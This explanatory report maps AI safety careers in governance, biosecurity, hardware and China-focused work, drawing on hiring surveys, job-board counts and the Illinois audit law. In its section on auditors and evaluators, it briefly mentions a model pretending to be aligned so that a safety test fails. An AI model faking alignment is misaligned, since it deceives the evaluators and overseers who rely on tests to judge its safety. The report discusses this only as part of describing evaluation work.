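# AI safety careers outside technical research: mapping governance, biosecurity, hardware and China-focused roles

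## What these careers are and why people map them

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including catastrophes that more capable future systems might cause or help people to cause. Technical researchers study how to make AI models behave as their makers intend. Other people work on the same risks in legislatures, ministries, think tanks and company policy teams. Four of their career paths are AI governance, biosecurity, computer hardware and work focused on China. Since about 2017, career advisers and training programmes have tried to map career paths like these by finding out which jobs exist, who can do them, and how people enter them from university or another profession.

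### Four routes and a job in each

AI governance covers the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the work of designing them. One job in the field is working on the staff of a US congressional committee. A member's personal staff answer constituents, manage the schedule and cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and do more bill drafting. According to *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, committee posts carry more influence over AI policy and are more competitive. People commonly start in a member's office and move to a committee later.

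Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and withstanding biological threats, whether deliberate or accidental. It matters to AI safety because AI could make some of those threats worse. Governments sometimes take on outside specialists temporarily. For example, a guest who discussed defences against engineered pandemics on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 later went on secondment to the UK Government (80,000 Hours, 2026).

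The hardware route concerns the chips that AI runs on. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments something physical to count and regulate. Compute governance means governing AI through these chips and the data centres that hold them. A researcher at a Washington think tank might design a scheme for monitoring the computing power that companies use to train large models, ask engineers whether it could work, and write a policy brief for officials. Research is the most common kind of role for hardware experts, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*.

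China-focused work requires an understanding of both the country and the risks. An official who specialises in Chinese technology policy at a Western government agency would fit the description in 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, as would someone who advises Western organisations on working with their Chinese counterparts.

### Why "non-technical" is a loose label

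People in the field often call this work "non-technical". *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which tries to count the field's workers, lists technical and non-technical organisations separately, but several appear on both lists. Epoch AI, a group that forecasts AI progress, has 5 workers on the technical list and 20 on the non-technical one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has 50 on the technical list and 25 on the non-technical one.

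Hardware careers fit the label "outside technical research" least well. Chip companies typically require a degree in computer engineering, and 80,000 Hours says that the expertise policy most needs comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware. Much biosecurity work also requires scientific training, since designing a system to detect new pathogens takes some knowledge of biology. These specialists produce rules, forecasts, defences or advice, whereas safety researchers produce methods for making models safe.

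Of these careers, technical governance is the closest to technical research. It covers governance tasks that need technical knowledge, such as designing evaluations, standards or ways of verifying that a developer has kept a promise. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before the companies released them. The companies took part voluntarily, but 80,000 Hours expected that the law might one day require such tests. The testers needed much the same skills as safety researchers, and used them to produce evidence that a company or a regulator could act on.

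### How people enter the field

Field-building means enlarging or strengthening a field by recruiting, training and advising people and finding them jobs. Field-builders describe the route into the field as a talent pipeline, a sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs.

Suppose a programme wants more people who can advise officials on chip exports. The groups they could come from are called candidate pools, and might include engineers at chip companies and junior staff at trade ministries. An engineer might take an evening course on AI policy and then win a fellowship. Fellowships are paid programmes of fixed length, usually three months to two years, that provide training, a mentor or a post. If the fellowship gives her a post in a ministry, a legislator's office or a think tank, that post is called a placement.

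Along the way she builds career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that widen her later options. 80,000 Hours advises people early in their careers to accumulate it instead of aiming at one specific job, so that they can act when a good opportunity comes. Some jobs also require a security clearance, which is a government's permission to handle classified information. The government first runs a background check, which can take many months.

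Generalists in AI safety work in operations, programme management, communications or field-building rather than specialising in research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, found many programmes that train researchers but few that train generalists. It also reported, on anecdotal evidence, that openings for generalists draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. If so, recruiting more applicants would not by itself fill the vacancies, which is the practical reason for mapping roles in detail before training anyone for them.

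### How the mapping began

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote an early map of these careers, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017). The charity 80,000 Hours published it on 7 June 2017, a day after announcing it in the first episode of its podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017).

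Brundage defined AI policy broadly, as the analysis and practice of society's decisions about AI, and divided the work into four roles: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruitment. He estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems. He listed eight places doing serious research on long-term questions and called the list nearly comprehensive. Because he did not know where a person would be best placed to implement AI policies over the long term, he advised readers to build career capital and take opportunities as they arose. 80,000 Hours now warns that his guide is probably out of date.

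Narrower guides followed. In 2018 the charity 80,000 Hours published its guide to coordination between China and the West and added China specialists to its list of priority careers. For *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, it spoke to three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several other people.

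Demand grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, as did interest in regulating AI and public discussion of catastrophic risks. The number of researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and 20 of the 45 organisations in its non-technical table have a founding date of 2023 or later. The 80,000 Hours archive dates its full review of AI governance careers to June 2023 and its hardware review to September 2023. Erich Grunewald wrote the hardware review as a contractor while working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. He knew the subject first-hand, but he was also describing demand for his own line of work.

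80,000 Hours has played a large part in this history, and its position affects how to read its advice. It helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of doing good. It publishes career guides, runs a job board and a podcast, and offers free individual advice. In 2025 it decided to concentrate on AI because it had come to think that most of the very best ways to have an impact through work now involve the transition to advanced AI (80,000 Hours, 2025). By June 2026, its *Top career paths* offered more than twenty guides, with separate entries for biosecurity, hardware, China-related work, congressional staffing and several kinds of AI policy.

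The charity labels each review by how deeply it investigated the career. Its reviews of US government work, hardware and China–West coordination are all labelled "medium-depth investigation", but the evidence behind them varies a good deal. For the China guide, the charity commissioned several weeks of research and called the result "very preliminary". For the hardware review, Grunewald estimated the number of specialists by asking people and counting those he knew of. The reviews are informed advice from people close to the field rather than labour-market studies.

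Other advisers classify these careers differently. EA Forum's *Career choice* contrasts the "paths" of 80,000 Hours, which are specific roles addressing specific problems, with the "aptitudes" of Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. An aptitude is an ability that can be built in many jobs and carried between causes. A table on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, also matches roles to skills. It lists government and government-facing think tanks as suitable for generalists, with the warning that such work probably takes a long time to have an impact. Thinking about aptitudes may be more useful for a student who does not yet know which jobs will exist in five years, but a training programme needs paths because it has to prepare people for posts that employers will offer.

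### Employers and the main funder

The 2023 governance review by 80,000 Hours sorts the work into six categories: government, policy research, industry, advocacy and lobbying, third-party auditing, and international coordination. In the United States, government includes the White House, federal departments, Congress and the states. Contractors such as the research organisation RAND work with these bodies, and people often move between contractors and government during a career. The main industry employers are the companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which need staff to write internal safety policies and deal with regulators. Universities and advocacy groups also hire.

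*FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers* (Brundage, 2024) describes a tradeoff between sectors. People in industry and government are closer to the newest technology and to decisions, but they have less freedom to publish. Academia and civil society offer more room for independent criticism but have fewer resources.

Much of the nonprofit part of the field depends on one funder, Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes, has supported AI safety since 2015, and also funds biosecurity.

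*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic money for AI safety at well over half. This is an informed impression, as the review gives no accounts to support it. The review also says that constraints on the organisation's own position keep it from funding some entire categories of projects. A promising programme in one of those categories may struggle to find money elsewhere.

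### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September 2025, gives the best available estimate of the field's size, about 1,100 full-time equivalents (part-time posts count as fractions). About 600 were in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in the same author's figures for 2022.

The author reached these totals by listing organisations, looking at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and published output, and then making "an intuitive guess". The non-technical figures need particular care, because growth from 100 to 500 in three years is about 70% a year, while the post's own model gives about 30%, which would have produced only about 220 people by 2025. Part of the apparent growth probably comes from counting more organisations.

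Some readers thought the total was too low. One estimated from the size of past corrections that the author might be undercounting technical researchers by 50 to 100%. Another, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), said that it was missing dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. The non-technical table omits RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, three think tanks that employ hardware specialists. It also lists no congressional offices and no organisations focused mainly on biosecurity. The figure of 500 is therefore a poor estimate of the workforce across the four routes.

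No reliable count for 2026 exists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, based on sources gathered in late April 2026, reports finding none and asks readers for one. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If that is even roughly right, more people will finish a fellowship that year than were working in the whole field according to the 2025 estimate.

### The order of the task

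Anyone planning a training programme has to settle several questions in order, because each answer limits the next. The planner first identifies which posts employers fail to fill, then describes the role closely enough to know what its holder does and must be able to do. Before choosing students, the planner also has to establish who may take the job. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, for instance, so a course that prepared foreign engineers for them would fail even if it taught them well. The planner can then choose a candidate pool, design training that supplies what this pool lacks, and select among the applicants. The last step is to measure the programme's counterfactual impact, the difference between what its graduates went on to do and what they would have done without it.

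## Finding out which roles are hard to fill

A role is hard to fill when an employer has the money and permission to hire for it but cannot find anyone acceptable within a reasonable time. No one regularly counts such vacancies in AI safety, so people trying to identify hard-to-fill roles have interviewed or surveyed employers, counted job advertisements, or counted the workers already in post.

### What each method can show

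Interviews are the best way to learn why a post stays empty. An interviewer can ask a hiring manager what went wrong with the last ten candidates, and may hear that three were excellent but nobody had time to supervise them. Interviewing is slow, so samples are small, and the interviewer decides whom to ask. A survey reaches more employers and asks them all the same questions, so researchers can count the answers. But a respondent who writes "policy experience" does not have to explain how much experience the organisation needs or what it would pay.

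Job advertisements are public and numerous, and they are firmer evidence than a stated wish to hire because they record a decision to open a post. But an advertisement looks the same whether the post is filled in a week or never. A count of advertisements also includes a junior post again each time an organisation advertises it, perhaps every six months, and misses a director's post that the board fills through a personal contact. Measuring difficulty would require a record of how long each vacancy lasted and whether anyone took the job.

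Headcounts, such as the 2025 estimate of the field's size, include only filled posts. If a headcount stops growing, it doesn't show whether the field ran out of candidates or money.

### What employers report

MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, carried out the most detailed recent interviews. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from organisations including AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. He chose the organisations based on MATS's own understanding of the field, and described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Most of the interviews concerned technical safety, and fewer dealt with governance.

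His main finding was a shortage of supervisors. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but each senior researcher can guide only a few before the quality of the guidance falls. Organisations short of supervisors cannot spend months training a beginner or easily recover from a bad hire, so they look for people who can set their own direction and contribute at once. They also rely heavily on the word of colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Beginners who are not hired do not become supervisors, so the shortage could sustain itself. Interviewees also expected AI tools to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers were better at spotting and correcting poor AI-written code.

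In governance, the main shortage was of people who know policy well and have direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Teichman thought people learn much of this only by doing the work, and recommended placing trainees inside real policy processes. He had few governance interviews, so a planner should confirm the shortage with governance employers before building a course around it.

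80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports broadly similar findings. The charity asked 38 people who run organisations in the field whom they found hardest to recruit. They named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. The charity did not publish how many gave each answer, so it is unclear whether many organisations struggled to find Mandarin speakers or only a few. Respondents also thought one to three years of policy experience was enough to start making a difference in an AI policy role.

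*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the training organisation BlueDot, describes a more demanding request. Hiring managers in research, policy and communications mainly wanted people who could lead work independently. They wanted a "policy lead" who had worked directly with government, built a strong network there and turned technical research into briefings. Few people could do all that in one to three years. The two sets of employers were probably thinking of different levels of seniority. An organisation may have no trouble finding policy analysts and still lack someone to lead them. A planner who knows only that "policy experience is scarce" cannot tell whether to train analysts or leads.

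### How little governance employers have published

The April 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* drew on all the posts and documents its author could find from roughly the previous three years. It found "close to zero" public information on hiring needs at governance organisations, and its author was less certain about this part of the field than about any other. Unpublished data suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, but readers cannot check these data.

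More is known about the supply of candidates. The author identified roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in the existential-risk community that prepare people for governance and policy work, and guessed that they produce fellows "in the mid-hundreds" each year. Most received plenty of applications, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements. Without a figure for vacancies, nobody can tell from public evidence whether the field needs another general governance fellowship.

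The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with offices in London and Washington, has since published a little about demand. In the call for its 2027 summer fellowship, it lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the field's most in-demand roles. It also reports a very large supply of beginners. Its job advertisement *Talent Program Manager* gives an acceptance rate of around 0.5% for its three-month fellowship, which has 60 to 70 places twice a year. Taken at face value, that means about 13,000 applications for each cohort. But GovAI writes in the same advertisement that experienced people are much of what the field needs most.

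*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still describes Sam Clarke's 2023 interviews as by far the most comprehensive public account of governance hiring. Clarke spoke to a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. They wanted researchers who could develop a valuable agenda of their own, including concrete policy proposals, and some company teams also wanted people to help put policies into effect. By 2025 and 2026, employers were putting more weight on government experience, management and engagement with officials. This change would be expected in a field that has proposals and needs someone to adopt them. But the later interviewers asked different organisations different questions, so some of the change may come from who was interviewed.

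### What job advertisements add

The April 2026 review, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, has the largest count. It covers the AI safety and security posts that 540 organisations had on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026, and counts the skill tags on them. The board gives each post one or more tags. Research appeared on 43% of posts and policy on 24%. Almost half of the policy posts also had the research tag, so a programme that teaches policy without research skills would prepare people for only part of this market.

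| Type of employer | Posts | Tagged research | Tagged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% |
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | 30% |

These four groups contain 1,700 of the 3,654 posts because the author left many organisations, particularly small companies, unclassified. The UK AI Security Institute distorts the public-sector row, since it accounts for 215 of the 386 posts and hires many software engineers. Of the other 171 public posts, 128 (75%) carried the policy tag.

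The author looked separately at 349 leadership posts, such as directors and heads of department. Management was tagged as a key skill for 52% of them, policy for 34% and research for only 9%. The author concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. However, the tags cover only the most important skills for each post, and many leaders may need untagged technical knowledge.

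Staff at 80,000 Hours choose which jobs to list, so changes in the listings partly reflect their decisions. According to the charity's *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the average number of AI posts rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024, but the charity had also become better at finding them. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, around the time the charity moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings. The charity warned that it may find nonprofit jobs more easily than others, and that employers seeking people with decades of experience often do not advertise.

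80,000 Hours changed its job board again in July 2026. It announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. That change would raise AI's share of the listings even if AI employers did no extra hiring.

A much smaller count, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), uses vacancies from employers' own hiring systems instead of the 80,000 Hours board. It covers 69 vacancies at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. On the 80,000 Hours board in 2023 and 2024, most AI posts were for people with one to nine years' experience. Employers may have become more demanding since then, but 6% of 69 is about four jobs, and the two counts use different definitions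 of experience.

### Why hundreds apply and the post stays empty

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) adds detail to the anecdotes about generalist posts that attract hundreds of mostly unsuitable applicants. It reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 organisation leaders and talent specialists. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Interviewees also described posts that stayed vacant for months despite many applicants.

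A simple calculation shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a Washington think tank advertises for a policy lead and receives 600 applications:

- 60 of the applicants have worked in government.
- 12 of those 60 know enough about AI risk to start without months of teaching.
- 4 of those 12 may legally work in the United States and are willing to live in Washington.

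One of the four takes a better-paid job, another withdraws, and two do badly in a work test, so the post stays empty after 600 applications. If the think tank advertised more widely and attracted another 600 similar applicants, it could expect four more candidates. A short AI course for the 48 former officials who lacked only knowledge of AI would add eight candidates if half of them learned enough and a third of those 24 could take a job in Washington. Training is most useful for people who already have the qualification that takes longest to acquire.

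The candidates in that example do lack something, but employers can also overlook suitable people or take too long to choose them. One hiring manager said that rounds routinely produced at least 20 candidates who seemed ready to advance. Other recruiters had met applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs, or who had impressive backgrounds but did poorly in trials. Some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior professional described an eight-stage hiring process that took eight months, for a job managing a small team.

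Some employers also have trouble judging experience from outside the field, as three organisations in these interviews admitted. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that favour familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate has attended. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a public health worker who had spent most of a long career in government wrote that several people had called former officials too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. Teichman's interviewees found government experience missing, so if many employers share that prejudice, they are causing part of the shortage themselves. One comment is not enough to show how common the prejudice is.

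These interviews probably overrepresent frustration. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after the researchers had published a first article about problems in the talent pipeline, and people who had moved into the field easily had less reason to respond. The first article drew on eight accounts from organisations, which also differed. One small research organisation, for example, had solved its latest operations staffing problem through a personal referral and no longer considered such hiring one of its main difficulties.

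### Matching the remedy to the shortage

Employers may say they have a "talent shortage" when they lack suitable people, money for posts, supervisors, or candidates who meet a legal requirement. Training more people helps with only some of these problems.

When suitable people are scarce, the remedy is to train more of them or look for them somewhere new. For example, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, considers research management a substantial bottleneck. The job requires some familiarity with AI safety research, but former project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do it well without being great researchers, so employers willing to hire them have far more people to choose from.

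People disagree about how far this applies to other generalist jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that organisations can typically hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but that programme managers usually need to know the field already. It also argues that there are almost no outside pools of experienced field-builders, because recruiters have no obvious group to approach. A reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed such people for decades, and suggested that AI safety organisations were looking in the wrong places. A recruiter could test this objection by advertising one post to those movements.

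If employers are turning away people they would gladly hire, more training only adds applicants for the same jobs. The remedy is to fund more posts, start new organisations or persuade managers to approve extra staff. Teichman found larger organisations that had the capacity to grow but were prevented by internal limits on staff numbers. Money may also be available but not reach employers. The April 2026 review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and that they leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. Hiring one more grantmaker could then create more jobs than running one more fellowship.

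A shortage of supervisors gets worse when more beginners arrive. Fixing it means hiring experienced managers, or paying senior staff to mentor and relieving them of other duties. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd, 2024), based on 31 interviews, found that the need for supervisors varies with the size of the organisation. It distinguished "iterators", who run experiments within an existing research agenda, from "amplifiers", who manage and support other people's research. According to the table MATS published, organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers more than iterators, while safety teams at the largest AI companies put iterators first.

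Some roles are hard to fill because the law bars most experts from taking them. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can employ only EU citizens. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office also faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The remedies are to teach eligible people about AI, persuade eligible experts to apply, or change the rule. An expert quoted in the article thought the pool of Europeans would be very small even if the office could hire more people, so the office may lack both eligible candidates and the capacity to hire them.

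A planner can usually tell these cases apart by asking an employer about its last vacancy instead of its general needs. If the employer would have hired three of the finalists but had only one post, it lacks posts. If it rejected promising people because nobody could train them, it lacks supervisors. The planner can also ask whether anyone declined an offer, since a low salary can look like a lack of candidates.

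### How independent the evidence is

Most of these findings are based on what employers say they want, and saying so doesn't commit them to hiring anyone. A manager can ask for ten years in government and a computer science degree without having the salary to attract such a person, or without being willing to accept someone with only one of the two.

The publications also share contributors and sources. Kidd wrote the 2024 MATS study, guided and helped edit Teichman's, supplied the views in the 80,000 Hours article on overlooked roles, and commented on a draft of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that most of it leans heavily on Kidd and MATS. Its author had been in the field for only four months when it appeared, and also wrote the job-board count with data from 80,000 Hours, which ran the survey of 38 leaders. Agreement among several of these publications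 that managers are scarce is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be, although 80,000 Hours adds that other leaders had told it much the same as Kidd.

Several of the organisations have something to gain from what they report. BlueDot ends its account of employers' needs by recommending its own free course, and MATS ends its report with an appeal for donations. The MATS finding on supervisors is more credible, because an organisation that trains junior researchers has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for the field to absorb them.

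Nobody has yet tested whether such studies predict hiring. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally assessed this, but that the categories still seemed sound and demand seemed to be shifting towards people who can start new lines of research. Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected such people to become more valuable within two years. Checking that forecast in late 2027 would require records of which posts employers opened, how long they took to fill and who got them.

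Until someone does that, older findings need to be read with care, especially where AI itself may change the work. Information security experts were already in demand in a 2023 survey, and the skill appears on 49% of the AI company posts in the job-board count. Even so, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes no prediction about how useful new security training would be, citing what Anthropic's Claude Mythos model can do in cybersecurity. A programme that starts planning in late 2026 may not have graduates until 2028, so it would help to ask employers again before each intake.

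## Governance roles: the different jobs and what each requires

Governance work includes drafting bills, testing models and winning over legislators. Someone who does one of these well may do another badly.

### Legislative and executive staff

Legislative staff draft bills and amendments, prepare questions for hearings and brief the politicians they work for. Politicians cannot master every subject they vote on, so they rely on people they trust. This gives even fairly junior staff some influence, as 80,000 Hours points out in its guide to US government work. A good staffer knows which committee controls a bill, who will object to it and what could pass this month. Officials often settle matters in informal conversation, so people who dislike networking tend to struggle, even if they know AI well.

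People reach these posts from campaigns, state legislatures and other political offices, or with a law or policy degree. Others come from technical jobs, and 80,000 Hours thinks knowing the technology is often worth more than a generic policy background. Almost every job in Congress is partisan, and one party may not hire someone who has donated to the other.

In the executive branch, White House advisers coordinate policy on science, budgets and national security, and the departments carry it out. Political appointees set a department's direction but leave when the administration changes, while civil servants stay. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because reaching a senior position takes so long. It sees more opportunity in state governments, which act faster and attract fewer applicants, although a federal law could override their work.

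Staff can do lasting harm because a law is harder to correct than a report. A staffer might push a weak measure that displaces a better one, or tie AI safety so closely to one party that the other dismisses it. The work also wears people out. In its 2023 governance review, 80,000 Hours reported that some people it had advised took policy jobs, burned out and left.

### Regulators

Regulators turn statutes into rules, publish standards, investigate companies and penalise those that break the law. Two of the main US bodies are in the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology produces technical standards and benchmarks for AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on chips.

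A regulator has to write precisely, weigh evidence and notice when a company has obeyed the wording of a rule but defeated its purpose. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* describes how, within months of the US chip restrictions of October 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip of the same basic design, adjusted to fall just under the limit. Lawyers, investigators and engineers can each do part of this work, and a law degree or doctorate can let someone enter the US bureaucracy at a higher level. Regulators without technical advice may write rules that companies easily avoid, while overcautious regulators may block technology that would have done a lot of good.

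### Researchers and technical governance specialists

Think-tank researchers write reports and policy proposals and brief officials on them. Newcomers often have degrees in politics, economics or law. The hardest part of the job is choosing a question whose answer somebody could act on, and several experts warned 80,000 Hours in 2023 that much AI governance research may prove useless. The charity suggested that newcomers test themselves by writing independently for about a month, but rarely continue much longer without funding or very encouraging feedback.

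Technical governance specialists work out whether a policy can achieve its aims, for example by choosing the threshold at which a rule applies or checking whether a regulator could detect cheating. Most have studied computer science, machine learning or another quantitative subject. They also have to explain technical ideas to people without that training, and some are disappointed to spend more time writing and talking than building. They earn less than they would in industry, and the gap grows with seniority. Their characteristic mistake is to design a test that misses the danger, which may lead officials to believe that an unsafe model is safe.

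### Company policy and compliance staff

At an AI company, policy staff write the internal rules for when a model is too risky to release. They also prepare the company's reports to governments and argue its case when legislators propose new laws. Compliance staff check that the company follows the law and its own rules. Both need to persuade engineers and executives who are under pressure to ship a product. Experience in law, security or government helps.

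Compliance work can become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies are more likely to do the minimum when they assess a system only because the law requires it (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

### Advocates

Advocates try to change what governments and companies do by campaigning, lobbying and drafting model bills. Journalists, activists and people who have worked for other causes bring useful experience. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours knew of few openings because there was not yet a large public movement on AI risk. Groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project now promote state AI safety bills.

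Advocacy can backfire by provoking opposition or polarising the public. An advocate who exaggerates a risk may also discredit colleagues who described it accurately.

### Auditors and evaluators

Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Auditors check whether the developer has done what the law or its own policy requires. One organisation may do both.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects outside evaluators to have the expertise to recognise when a test has failed, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. Anthropic also expects them to have financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues call for specialists in subjects including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, and for scrutiny of the incentives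 inside the company. No single person knows all this, so an audit firm has to hire a team.

The main danger is that evaluators depend on the company they are reviewing. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposed that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

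### Clarke's aptitudes and the question of technical depth

Sam Clarke, who interviewed governance employers in 2023, also sorted the field's work by aptitude. The table's last column adds the jobs that seem to depend most on each aptitude.

| Aptitude | What the person does | Jobs that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Macrostrategy | Weighs many considerations on broad, loosely defined questions, such as what AI policy should aim for | Researchers |
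| Policy development | Turns an aim into a concrete proposal, using knowledge of how an institution really works | Researchers, legislative staff, regulators |
| Well-scoped research | Answers a defined question, often from deep knowledge of one subject | Researchers, technical specialists |
| Distillation | Clarifies existing ideas and writes them up | Researchers, legislative staff |
| Public communication | Explains AI issues to the public, companies and policymakers | Advocates |
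| Political and bureaucratic work | Advances to an influential post in or near an institution and helps it decide well | Government staff, company policy staff |
| Management and mentorship | Directs other people's work and develops their ability | Senior people in every job |

Clarke drew on about three years of governance work and roughly five hours of conversations with people who were hiring. He was more confident about the research aptitudes than the practical ones, and the list reflects this, since its first four rows are all kinds of research or writing. 80,000 Hours, however, thinks implementing a policy is often a bigger bottleneck than devising one.

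The political and bureaucratic aptitude covers Senate aides, career civil servants and company lobbyists, who need different credentials and contacts. None of the aptitudes describes someone who builds tests for models or inspects a company's records.

Clarke and 80,000 Hours also set different technical requirements. Clarke wanted researchers to be comfortable with probability and statistics but thought a science or engineering background unnecessary. For US government work, 80,000 Hours asks for enough fluency to engage seriously with the technology and the debates around it. Its guide to technical governance sets a higher bar. It says people in the field should be able to follow machine learning papers and preferably write code, and those doing technical research need many of the skills of a safety researcher. But it also says that a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly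 valued in Washington, and that advising officials takes less expertise than many people think.

These standards are easier to reconcile when a planner considers what each person has to produce. A committee aide has to understand an evaluation report and know whom to ask about its weak points, while the person who designed the evaluation has to know how a model might have cheated. A course that taught both to the same depth would either teach the aide more than the job requires or leave the evaluator unprepared.

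80,000 Hours says that technical governance has far more open roles than qualified people. It gives no vacancy figures to support this.

### One policy from idea to enforcement

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already required developers to publish information about their safety practices. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from relying on developers' own documents to having someone else verify them.

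State proposals to require third-party AI audits failed several times at first. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) traces them back to SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024. The original draft of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but that requirement was gone by the time the governor signed it. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have required an outside audit at least once a year. At the proposal stage, a policy needs researchers who can say what an auditor should check and advocates who will take a defeated proposal to another legislature.

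Drafting AI legislation takes both legal and technical expertise. Illinois's frontier AI bill, SB 315, entered the legislature in January 2025 and passed on 29 May 2026, according to BillTrack50. Its drafters borrowed many duties from California and New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They applied the audit duty to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A legislative lawyer can write such a definition, but a technical specialist has to check it, because a badly chosen number could exempt a dangerous model.

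Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Their policy staff will write the framework, and their compliance staff will have to show that employees follow it.

**Auditing.** From 1 January 2028, the law also requires developers to hire an auditor every year. The audit firm must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. It must not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on its findings. Its report must describe any material departure from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The audit team therefore needs someone who can read engineering records and someone who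 can tell whether the managers responsible for safety have any real power.

**Enforcement.** Developers must publish a redacted report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The agency will also receive reports of serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours, so it needs staff who can judge technical claims quickly. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, and needs investigators and litigators to do so.

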